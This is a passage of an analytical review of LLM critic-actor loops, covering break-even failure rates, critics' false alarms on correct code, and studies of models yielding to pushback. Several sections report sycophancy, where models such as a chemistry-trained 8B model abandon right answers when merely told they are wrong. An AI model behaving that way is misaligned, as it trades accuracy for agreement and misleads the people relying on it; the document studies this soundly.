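The gains on ALFWorld fit the formula, since the agents failed at least 85% of those tasks, leaving few successes for the critic to disrupt. The largest gain, 2.8 points, is close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect. GAIA fits less well, because Qwen failed 81% of those tasks and still scored lower with the critic. With only 90 runs per version, that drop could be noise, but MiniMax's loss of 30 points or more could not. A high failure rate doesn't make critique useful if the agent can't recover. In a separate test on software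 bugs, where Qwen wrote a single patch without tools or debugging, it failed 90% of the time. Rollback lowered its score by 2.2 points, and the warning changed nothing.

In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, for example, Qwen answered 58 correctly alone. With the critic, it corrected 7 of its 42 wrong answers but lost 11 of the 58 correct ones, ending at 54. That makes r about 17%, d about 19% and the break-even failure rate about 53%, well above Qwen's 42%.

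One question was which star of the television show *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent could have answered "Laurie Metcalf" immediately, but an intervention interrupted it at the first step and it started searching instead. The search set off another intervention, and after 18 steps the agent ran out of moves without answering. This happened often with MiniMax. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

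### Why good prediction was not enough

AUROC measures only how well a predictor ranks runs, so adding the same amount to every risk score leaves it unchanged but pushes more runs over the threshold. The critic interrupted Qwen at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions, although Qwen alone would have failed only 42. Even with the best threshold, Qwen scored 54%, below the 57% it scored alone.

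The timing of the interruptions made little difference. At the standard threshold, the critic lowered Qwen's score to 51%, while random interruptions at the same rate lowered it to 49%. Every disruption the researchers analysed began with an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Qwen scored 53% when interventions were allowed only after step 5.

A predictor can also get a high AUROC by recognizing hard tasks instead of failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90, even though its scores don't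 distinguish failed attempts from successful ones at the same task.

In their larger tests, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within a task. Early monitors that used the agent's behavior scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, and the researchers estimated that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. They did not test Vasudev's critic, so it is unknown how much of its 0.94 reflects task difficulty. Task difficulty is still useful for deciding which tasks should get a critic, because it is an estimate of p.

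None of this explains why MiniMax collapsed on HotPotQA while GLM barely changed. Vasudev and colleagues point partly to the rescaled risk scores, which cut interventions by 71% for GLM but only 3% for MiniMax. But with the original scores, the two agents faced similar numbers of interventions, 2.5 per task for GLM and 2.8 for MiniMax, and GLM still lost no more than 3 points, so they must have reacted differently to being interrupted.

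### The limit on what a perfect predictor could add

A larger critic was no better at predicting failure. The critic used in the experiments had 0.6 billion parameters and an AUROC of 0.936. The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter critic in four ways, and its best AUROC was 0.927. They suspect that the variety of the training data was the main constraint. They did not let the larger critic intervene, so we don't know whether its interventions would have done less harm.

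They also estimated what a perfect predictor could achieve by counting only the interventions on runs that would otherwise have failed. This sets d to zero in the formula and leaves a gain of p × r. On HotPotQA, the estimated gain was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running each agent twice and always keeping the better result would have gained the same models 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. Always choosing the better result also requires a perfect judge, so neither set of gains is achievable in practice.

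The limit lets us estimate MiniMax's disruption rate. If repairs raised the score by 4 points and it still fell by 26, disruption must have lowered it by about 30. MiniMax was right on 64% of the questions, so d was about 47%, r was about 11% and the break-even point was about 81%. This agrees with the paper's statement that MiniMax lost 7.3 tasks for each one it recovered, but not with a table in the paper's appendix, which lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries for MiniMax. Those counts would leave the score almost unchanged, so they can't explain the 26-point drop.

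Jin and colleagues could also predict which of Qwen3.5-9B's failures error feedback would rescue (AUROC 0.945), but this brought little benefit. Using feedback only on apparent failures gave 42.1% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for using it every time. Disruptions fell from 2.2 to 0.9 per 100 tasks, but the selective method used 68% more tokens because the model always had to make a first attempt without feedback.

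### Testing on a small sample first

Since r and d are hard to guess, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them. They run about 50 tasks with and without the critic, estimate p, r and d, and use the critic only if p is well above d / (r + d). A pilot on ALFWorld correctly indicated that intervention would help. The researchers did not test whether rates measured on one kind of task carry over to another, and think they probably don't.

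With a pilot of fifty tasks, the estimated change in score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, if outcomes change as often as they did in Qwen's 100-question run. That is enough to detect a loss as large as MiniMax's, but the pilot could easily miss a loss of 4 points. The estimates of the separate rates are even less certain. For example, an agent that solves 6% of ALFWorld tasks will solve about three in the pilot, so the estimate of d will depend on only those three tasks.

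Smaller pilots can also work when the differences are large. Jin and colleagues used 20 tasks per benchmark to decide whether to replace Qwen3.5-9B with a stronger model. This approach averaged 57.4 and cost 36% less than always using the stronger model, which averaged 53.5. Using the same pilot to decide whether to add error feedback did no better than always adding it.

### When the critic gives reasons

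Vasudev's critic was much smaller than the agents it judged and only warned them that something might be wrong, so the study is better evidence for the arithmetic than for what a strong critic would do. In one variation, the agent wrote a short explanation for each warning. Compared with the standard warning, this raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without the critic, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

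*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) tested something closer to a real critique. Opera is a system that reviews coding agents as they work, usually with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. The critic doesn't have to comment, but any comment must identify one problem, cite evidence, propose a correction and include a way to check that the problem is gone. A second call to the same model can reject the comment before the agent sees it.

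In one case, an agent had run eight code searches with an option its search tool did not support, while hiding the error messages. The critic pointed this out and supplied a search that worked. The agent then solved a task it had failed in all three runs without the critic.

On average, Opera helped all four actors on all three coding benchmarks, with one exception. The weakest actor, Qwen3.5-9B, solved nothing on the hardest benchmark with or without Opera, so p was 100% and r was zero. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Qwen3.5-9B gained 15.0 points, while the stronger Qwen3.8-27B gained only 4.0, from 75.3% to 79.3%.

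Some losses don't show in those averages. On tasks where the critic had sent a note, Mei and colleagues counted a rescue when an actor solved a task it had never solved alone, and a regression when it failed a task it had always solved alone. Stronger actors had higher rates of both, and weaker actors rarely regressed. The researchers suggest that stronger actors act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is needed.

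If that is right, a more responsive actor may have the same break-even point. Doubling both r and d leaves d / (r + d) unchanged and doubles the gain or the loss. But Opera's rates can't go straight into the formula, because they leave out tasks that an actor solved only some of the time. They also include some luck, since an actor that solves a task 80% of the time has about an even chance of passing all three runs, and it will still fail a later run one time in five.

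When the researchers removed the checks on opening and closing notes, Qwen3.8-27B's gain fell from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 8.9 to 4.5 on the hardest benchmark, and from 4.0 to 3.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. They attribute the drops to harmful notes that the checks would have stopped. But the checks also kept notes open until the agent had fixed the problem, so some of the lost gain may have come from fewer repairs rather than from harmful notes.

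## Why does a model give up a right answer?

In the simplest case, the critic reports a fault that a right answer doesn't have, and the actor changes the answer to fix it. This can happen between any two models, whether or not they belong to the same family.

The critic's *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of right answers in which it reports a fault. The actor's *yielding rate*, g, is the share of these falsely criticized answers that end up wrong. In a loop like Chen's, which stops when the critic finds nothing to fix, the actor can lose a right answer in the first round only after a false alarm. The disruption rate for that round is then

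d = f × g.

| False-alarm rate | d if the actor yields to 10% | d if it yields to 30% | d if it yields to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| 60% | 6% | 18% | 42% |

A harsh critic that objects to 60% of right answers, paired with a firm actor that gives in to 10% of those objections, spoils about 6% of right answers. A careful critic that objects to 6% of right answers, paired with a compliant actor that gives in to 70% of those objections, spoils a similar share, about 4%.

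Multiplying rates from separate experiments will probably underestimate d. Researchers usually measure yielding by objecting to every answer, but a critic is likely to raise more false alarms on hard questions, where the actor is also less certain and so probably yields more often. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that, on moral questions, a mildly worded contrary opinion moved models about 40 points more when their own repeated answers were split than when they all agreed.

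### How often critics object to correct work

The best measurements come from code, because tests can help show whether a program is right. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge whether each program met its written requirement. Under one prompt, they had to answer only yes or no. Under the longest prompt, they also had to explain any fault and supply a fix, which is closer to what a critic does in a loop.

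The longer prompt made the models reject more correct programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, calculated from the original results that the models rejected 60.7% of the correct programs on average when they also had to explain and fix, 18.8 percentage points more than when they gave only a verdict.

Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under the original scoring, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct, but many of these rejections were justified. The released test code for one of the three benchmarks defined its checks but never ran them, so some faulty programs had been labeled correct. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked for only a verdict,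 and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. They missed about 1% of the buggy programs under either prompt.

Errors in an answer key can make a critic look worse than it is. They can also inflate the disruption rate, because when the key marks a wrong answer as right, an actor that follows a sound critique and changes that answer may lose credit.

The low rates may not hold outside short Python and Java programs. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed descriptions of computer hardware. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, even though all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

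Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks for an explanation and a fix, but the model gives its yes or no before the explanation. Unless it reasons privately first, a bad explanation can't have misled it, so the request alone must have made "no" more likely. One plausible reason is that people mostly ask for explanations and repairs when something is broken, and a model trained on their text reproduces the pattern.

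Jin and Chen also warn that models may infer requirements nobody stated, predict crashes without evidence, or mistake a style preference for a requirement. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes similar cases. Some models marked down correct code because it used parts of the standard Java library that the excerpt did not show, and others objected to qualities unrelated to correctness.

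A critique that wrongly faults working code may do no harm, since the actor can rewrite the program into another one that works. But when a question has only one right answer, an actor that changes that answer will be wrong.

### How often actors give in

Models have long been quick to change their answers when questioned. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed 46% of their answers on average when asked "are you sure?" Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with the person it is talking to at the expense of the truth.

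Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, measured it with unusually good controls. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The model first imitated a stronger model's explanations, then trained on its own correct answers, and finally underwent preference training on pairs of its own answers, which made the right answer in each pair more likely than the wrong one.

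After each stage, the model answered 5,000 test questions. The researchers then sent the same second message whether or not the first answer was right. In one version, they told the model its answer was incorrect and asked it to find the error. As controls, they neutrally asked it to review its work, or discarded the first answer and had it start again. The table shows the percentage of right answers that became wrong and of wrong answers that became right.

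| Second message | Right to wrong, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Wrong to right, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral review | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| "There may be an issue" | 10.6 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Told it was wrong | 31.0 | 21.5 | 32.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Told an evaluator marked it wrong | 26.6 | 19.9 | 30.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
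| Told it was correct | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| None, fresh attempt | 41.8 | 28.0 | 25.1 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 17.4 |

A second look does little damage by itself, as the neutral review shows. Claiming that an answer contained an error multiplied the loss of right answers by about five after the first stage and nine after the last. The model corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers after this claim, compared with about 17% on a fresh attempt.

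These numbers are roughly what we would expect if the model replaced about a third of its answers, right or wrong, with a new guess. A third of 17% is just under 6%. The researchers likewise conclude that the model treated the message as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence to weigh.

The claim of error lowered accuracy relative to the neutral review by 3.7 points after the first stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after the third. The loss grew partly because the model had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair by stage 3, rather than only because it complied more. It gave up nearly the same share of its right answers after stage 1 as after stage 3. If it had started from its stage 3 accuracy but given up right answers and repaired wrong ones at its stage 1 rates, the loss would have been about 7.6 points.

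Preference training had a clearer effect. Between stages 2 and 3, the share of right answers lost rose from 21.5% to 32.3%, while repairs hardly changed. The training pairs contrasted right and wrong chemistry and contained no objections from a user, so the increase doesn't fit the common explanation of sycophancy, that training rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. The researchers trained each version only once. They also tested feedback only on this small model, so a larger model might respond differently.

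### Criticism and the claim of error

A real critique usually gives reasons as well as a verdict. Chang and Geng (2026) separated the two in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, using yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In the method that gives the paper its name, a model receives criticism of its causal reasoning but isn't told whether its answer is right.

Chang and Geng first asked "Are you sure?" about 20 right answers from each of six models. Four models gave up none, GPT-4 Turbo gave up one, and GPT-5.2 gave up four. They suggest that stronger models are more vulnerable to such challenges, but four answers are weak evidence. In a later run with about 49 right answers, GPT-5.2 gave up none.

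In that later run, GPT-4o wrote critiques without seeing the correct answers. Some of the messages also included a statement that the model had answered incorrectly. The values in the table are again percentages.

| Message | GPT-4 Turbo, right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | GPT-5.2, right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 6.1 | 53.5 | 0 | 93.8 |
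| Told it was wrong, no critique | 30.6 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 84.5 |
| Critique of the causal reasoning | 0 | 55.9 | 0 | 93.1 |
| Same critique, and told it was wrong | 10.2 | 84.7 | 27.1 | 91.4 |

Neither model gave up a right answer when given the critique alone. With none of 49 lost, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that is far below the 30% for a bare claim of error. If a critic's verdict causes most of the harm and its reasons cause little, then Chen's labels, which mark steps as incorrect, are a risky way to give feedback.

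The GPT-5.2 results need more caution than the GPT-4 Turbo results. GPT-5.2 failed 3.7% of the 1,360 questions in February and about 99% in April, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model behind the interface. A 99% failure rate would leave only about ten right answers, not 49, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The high repair rates are also partly due to the format, since a model that abandons a wrong "yes" can only answer "no", while a chemist's question has countless wrong answers. Even so, telling GPT-4 Turbo that every answer was wrong would have lowered its accuracy by about 17 points, according to the formula from the previous section, because it initially failed 12.5% of the questions. The critique alone would have raised its accuracy by about 7 points.

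Tone may matter too. Chang and Geng compared polite and authoritative critiques on five models, all now old, using 1,000 questions for each. The authoritative tone raised the reported rate of abandoning right answers by 8.2 to 14.8 points in four models and barely changed it in GPT-4o. Yet the net effect ranged from 16 fewer right answers per 1,000 questions to 6 more. The percentages must refer to a small subset of the questions, since 14.8% of GPT-3.5's right answers would be well over 100, far more than the largest net loss.

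False content lowered accuracy more clearly. When the researchers answered the same five models with a confident but incorrect causal claim, accuracy fell by 4.0 to 8.8 points. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), appeals to authority made models yield more often, whether their first answer was right or wrong. But Aneesh and colleagues' model yielded slightly less when the verdict came from an evaluator. The earlier experiment with unanimously wrong peers showed that agreement among peers can also persuade a model without any argument.

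### Checking the answer or just changing it

Two models can change their answers equally often for very different reasons. Huang and Zhang tested this with arithmetic problems in which a short program repeatedly updates two counters, and the model had to say whether one counter would end above a threshold. They replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback, so they could subtract the changes that happened without it.

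Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to a civil challenge by redoing the calculation. For four of the six civil challenges, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and about 85% to 94% of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer instead, and did so 98% of the time when it showed no working. When given a contrary opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

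Keeping the original reasoning in the conversation may help an actor keep a right answer. Pushback made Sonnet abandon its answer 4 to 6 points more often when the conversation included a full correct derivation, compared with 17 to 32 points more often when it included just the final value and verdict. A faulty derivation could also protect a wrong answer, and the evidence for a benefit was inconclusive on a new set of problems. Still, this suggests one reason why the chemistry model changed its answer so easily. Its software removed the earlier reasoning, leaving only the final answer when the objection arrived. Critique loops that remove reasoning from earlier turns, as OpenAI advises for its GPT-OSS models, may make the actor easier to sway in the same way.

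The amount of room a model has to reason also affects how it responds to a challenge. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) challenged small open models' answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. With at most 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

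Part of that gain probably didn't come from the challenge. The model had to choose its first answer without reasoning, so the second turn was its first chance to work through the question. A neutral request to think again would have separated the two effects. The result still shows that a tight token limit can make a model seem less likely to change its answer than it is, or cut off its reply while it is still checking. Even with 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 38.7% of its right answers when the limit cut its reply short, compared with 12.4% when it finished.

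Larger models can also give up right answers. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-max on biology questions with feedback that contained no new facts. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. The percentages fit a test of 172 questions, in which the model changed 12 of its 88 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 8 of its 84 wrong answers. A net loss of four answers could easily be due to chance, and the model's accuracy rose slightly in chemistry and earth science.

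### When models keep a wrong answer

Models also often keep a wrong answer after a critique. *Feedback Friction*, an earlier paper cited by Xu and colleagues, found that models struggle to use even strong outside feedback. In one of Chang and Geng's larger tests, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 58.7% of its wrong answers after a critique of its causal reasoning. The rest stayed wrong, even though correcting them only required switching between yes and no.

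Chang and Geng call GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 stubborn because, in an earlier run, the models corrected only 31.4% and 24.5% of their wrong answers when asked "Are you sure?" They corrected 90.5% and 77.6% when told the answer was wrong and given a critique based on the benchmark's own explanation. But stubbornness does not look like a stable trait of either model. In a later run, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 53.5% of its errors and GPT-5.2 corrected 93.8% when asked the same question.

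A model that resists true criticism corrects fewer of its wrong answers, so it gains less to offset the right answers it gives up under false criticism. The chemistry model both resisted true criticism and gave in to false criticism. After preference training, it would have had to fail about 83% of the questions, or 32.3 / (32.3 + 6.4), for a message saying its answer was wrong to leave its score unchanged. It failed only 58%, so the message lowered its score even though it was true more often than not.

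Making models less willing to change their answers is a poor solution if it also blocks good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer without new information from correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence, and argues that efforts to reduce the first should preserve the second. Training can reward the two differently, as Xu and colleagues' method does.

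### Is it reasonable to defer to a stronger critic?

Whether an actor should believe a critic depends on how often the actor is wrong. Farrag found that explain-and-fix reviews flagged 5.9% of correct programs and missed 0.8% of faulty ones. If 10 of an actor's 100 programs are faulty, a critic with these error rates will object to about 9.9 faulty programs and 5.3 correct ones, so nearly two thirds of its objections are right. If only 2 of the 100 are faulty, a critic with the same error rates will object to about 2 faulty programs and 5.8 correct ones, so about three quarters of its objections are false.

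The same data give a rough estimate of what would happen if an actor accepted every fix. When critics correctly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed the tests 93.1% of the time. An actor with 10 faulty programs in 100 would repair about 9.2 of them and spoil at most 5.3 correct ones. With 2 faulty programs in 100, it would repair about 1.8 and spoil up to 5.8. If every false alarm ruined a working program, the actor would break even at a failure rate of about 6%. Deferring to a critic this accurate would be sensible for most actors.

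A stronger critic can still be less reliable at finding faults than at answering questions. An actor that always copied the critic's own answer would get the same score as the critic. On GPQA, copying GLM-5.1's answers would have raised Nemotron's score by 7 points, but in Chen's experiment the score fell by 18 points when GLM-5.1 critiqued Nemotron's answers.

If that loss is real, deference to better answers can't explain it. GLM-5.1 may have wrongly criticized right answers far more often than it makes errors when solving problems itself, or Nemotron may have abandoned right answers without adopting GLM-5.1's. Nemotron scored 56.6% after one round, so it lost at least 29% of its right answers. If it gave in 30% of the time, about as often as the chemistry model and GPT-4 Turbo did when told they were wrong, GLM-5.1 would have had to criticize about 95% of Nemotron's right answers. If Nemotron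 always gave in, criticizing 29% of them would have been enough.

The code result is harder to explain this way. For false criticism alone to cause a loss that large in the first round, f × g would have to be at least 80%. Neither rate can exceed 100%, so GLM-5.1 would have had to object to at least four in five working programs, and Nemotron would have had to break at least four in five of the programs it was wrongly told to fix.

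## How can a correct critique still make the answer worse?

A critique can be accurate in every statement and still lead the actor to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose an answer is right but one step lacks a justification. If the critic points this out, the actor may rewrite the step and end up with a wrong answer. If the first answer is wrong, an accurate critique can leave the actor less likely to fix it than a fresh attempt would. On tasks with graded scores, such as writing, the revision can also be worse than the draft.

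False criticism doesn't explain losses like these, so they are the best place to look for distribution shift as a cause of its own.

### How large the shift must be

P is the actor's distribution over answers to a question when it works alone, and Q is its distribution after critique, averaged over the possible first answers and critiques. If R is the set of right answers, the actor's accuracy on that question is P(R) without the critic and Q(R) with it.

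The *total variation distance* (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. Adding up the differences answer by answer and halving the sum gives the same number:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

The definition covers the set R, so accuracy can't change by more than this distance. Nemotron's apparent loss of 18.1 points on GPQA therefore requires a distance of at least 0.181, averaged over the questions. On a four-option question, for example, an actor might give the right option 79% and each wrong option 7% when alone, then 61% and 13% after critique, which is a distance of 0.18.

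The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the distributions by ratio instead of by difference:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y) / P(y)).

It takes the answers that the actor writes after critique and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable the critique made them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

KL(Q‖P) ≥ 2 × TV(P, Q)².

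Nemotron's loss thus requires a divergence of at least 2 × 0.181², or about 0.066 nats. The four-option example comes to 0.084.

At the minimum of 0.066 nats, the critique makes the revised answers only about 7% more probable, on geometric average, than they would be without it. Almost any critique will change the full text of an answer by more than that. If an actor opens with an apology 1% of the time when alone and every time after a critique, the distance is at least 0.99 and the divergence is at least 4.6 nats, about 70 times the minimum, even if no final answer changes.

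The bound gives the smallest shift that could produce the loss, but a shift of that size or larger may be harmless or even helpful. By the same formula, Claude Opus 4.1's gain of 79.7 points from checklist feedback required a distance of at least 0.797. The bound also applies whatever caused the shift, since false criticism and tight length limits change the actor's distribution too. Saying that Nemotron lost accuracy because its distribution shifted only restates the loss, unless one can also say which feature of the critiques caused the shift.

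### Could the tokenizer be to blame?

Chen names two such features, Nemotron's tokenizer and its reasoning style, but tests neither. The tokenizer is an unlikely cause, because Nemotron never receives GLM-5.1's tokens. GLM-5.1 generates a critique as a series of numbers, each standing for a token in its own vocabulary. Software converts the numbers to ordinary text, and the loop puts that text into Nemotron's prompt. Nemotron's tokenizer then splits the text by its own rules, as it would if a person had typed it.

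Many models also perform fairly well when text is tokenized badly. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) randomly split text into valid tokens, producing sequences the models had not been trained on. Across 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their original performance. At that rate, a score of 79.2% would fall by about 5 points rather than 18.

This is the favorable end of the range. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the damage varies widely between languages, models and tasks. But a critique passed as text doesn't arrive with non-canonical tokenization. The tokenizer explanation would make more sense if the models exchanged tokens directly.

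### Continuing from text the actor would not have written

Reasoning style is harder to rule out. A *reasoning model* writes out its working before it answers. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) used two tests to examine what happens when someone else's text appears in that working, on 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The recoverability test measures whether a model can return to a problem after a distraction. Li and Goyal took 200 math questions that every model had solved eight times out of eight. They cut off the model's reasoning partway through, added a short phrase such as "Wait. Let me think", and pasted in part of its reasoning about a different question. The model then had to continue and answer the original question.

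The guidability test measures whether a model can build on good reasoning from a stronger one. Li and Goyal chose questions that the model had solved at most once in eight tries, started its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's solution, and let it finish. Five of the models had too few such questions for this test.

The table gives math results for six of the models, in percent.

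| Model | Math score alone | Recovered from distraction | Recovered, own first paragraph kept | Solved with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 6.1 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 97.5 | 5.7 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 56.8 | 8.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 84.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 83.5 | not tested |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 57.1 | not tested |

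Across all 15 models, distraction lowered accuracy on these questions from 100% to 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B had the best math score when working alone but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle unexpected text in its context.

But this test doesn't show that text from another family is harmful. The distracting text came from the same model, and when Li and Goyal used text from other models instead, the average was almost the same, at 74.4%. The distraction was also irrelevant to the question and looked like the model's own thought, whereas a critique is about the question and the actor can usually see that it comes from someone else.

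The distraction was most harmful at the start, where models tend to restate the question. Keeping the model's own first paragraph helped 12 of the 15 models, even though that paragraph rarely contains real problem-solving. Models therefore seem to do worse partly because they lose track of the question.

Li and Goyal also found that training affects how well a model recovers. They trained small models on correct solutions from three teachers. The models taught by AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, despite similar benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning, which lets a model try problems and rewards right answers, then raised recovery by 15.3 to 28.9 points. Li and Goyal suggest that a model trained only on successful solutions learns what good reasoning looks like, but not what to do when reasoning goes wrong. This fits the conjecture that an actor's training can leave it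 badly prepared for unfamiliar text.

Unfamiliar text does almost no harm when it is correct. Li and Goyal gave each model the start of another model's correct reasoning on questions that the first model could already solve every time. The models still answered 98.1% to 99.7% of them correctly. This is the closest test of mismatch alone, and accuracy fell by at most about 2 points. However, mismatch might do more harm on questions that the models only sometimes solve.

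In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found much the same with nine reasoning models. When they inserted one correct step from a different model into an actor's reasoning, the actor nearly always reached the right answer. In one example, the actor wrote "Wait", checked the inserted step, found it correct and carried on.

Their models also recovered well from irrelevant text, unlike many of Li and Goyal's. The most likely reason is that Von Recum and colleagues inserted only a single step or paragraph, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a whole solution. When Li and Goyal doubled the length of their insertions on a harder set of questions, R1-Qwen-1.5B's recovery rate fell from 40.8% to 26.0% for distractions placed a fifth of the way through. Most critiques are short compared with a reasoning model's working, which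 should limit this kind of harm.

### When only the style changes

In an experiment that comes closer to what Chen has in mind, von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the actor's reasoning. They reviewed 100 of the paraphrases by hand to check that they kept the original meaning. Of the seven changes they tried, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though others inserted errors or random characters.

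The rewriting seems to have removed expressions of doubt, such as "let me check". These normally appeared in about 15% of sentences, but in only 7% of the sentences in the rewritten reasoning and 8% of those the actor wrote afterward, so the actor had picked up the more confident style. Early rewrites also shortened several models' reasoning by about 60%. Adding the word "Wait" after an early rewrite recovered 3 points on logic problems, which suggests that the missing doubt caused part of the loss.

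In this case, a distribution shift did harm without any false statement. A confidently worded critique might have a similar effect, particularly if it approves most of a solution and discourages the actor from rechecking those steps. But accuracy stayed high overall, and replacing the actor's reasoning changes its context more than adding a critique does. In Chen's loop, the actor's solution stays in the prompt unchanged.

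### A method the actor cannot carry out

Good advice doesn't help a model that can't follow it. In Li and Goyal's guidability test, no model averaged more than 9.2% on the shared set of hard math questions across the four lengths of guidance. Even when given 80% of a stronger model's solution, the best model solved only 14.2%. Without guidance, the models had solved these questions in at most one in eight attempts (12.5%), so the guidance brought little or no benefit, although the test doesn't show that it did harm.

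On larger sets of questions chosen separately for each model, the average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the answer. Models sometimes rejected that answer and pursued a wrong approach.

The coding results include a clearer case of harm. After seeing 80% of the guide's reasoning, R1-Qwen-1.5B passed 66.0% of the tasks when forced to answer immediately, but only 60.8% when allowed to reason further. DeepMath-1.5B showed a similar drop, from 60.0% to 55.3%. The other five models did about as well or better with more reasoning. On some tasks, the guide had given the two weaker performers enough to answer correctly, but they got the answer wrong after continuing the reasoning themselves.

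Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, give this problem a name. A strategy is *executable* for a model if suggesting it makes the model more likely to solve the problem. They distinguish this from how often the strategy appears in successful solutions. The measure depends on the model m and on the prompt and settings π, as well as on the problem x and strategy s:

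U(s | x; m, π) = probability that m solves x when given s under π.

One study collected 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. It extracted the strategies from each solution and gave them one at a time to two small reasoning models. The strategies that were common in successful solutions were not reliably the ones that helped the models.

The source of a strategy also mattered. Suggestions to split a problem into cases or set up coordinates tended to work better when they came from a model's solution, while suggestions to use similar triangles or prime factorization tended to work better when they came from a person's solution. Liang and colleagues think that abstract advice helps when it immediately simplifies the problem, and step-by-step advice helps when the solution takes a lot of routine work. In one example, a person's strategy and a model's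 strategy each failed alone but worked together.

The same idea applies to critiques. For a given actor, the value of a critique c is

P(right | x, y₀, c) − P(right | x, y₀),

the actor's chance of ending up right with the critique minus its chance when it revises without one. Nothing in this definition depends on whether the critique is true. A true critique has negative value if it sends the actor into a calculation that it usually gets wrong.

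Correct information is much less likely to make the answer worse when the actor needs to do little work to use it. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), correct hints raised accuracy on every set of problems, most of all where models had scored poorly. Accuracy was about the same or slightly lower when the hint was written as an equation instead of stated plainly.

### Giving up a method that works

An actor can also drop a method it was using well. The vague critique in Chen's counting example had this effect, even though it correctly identified the answer as wrong.

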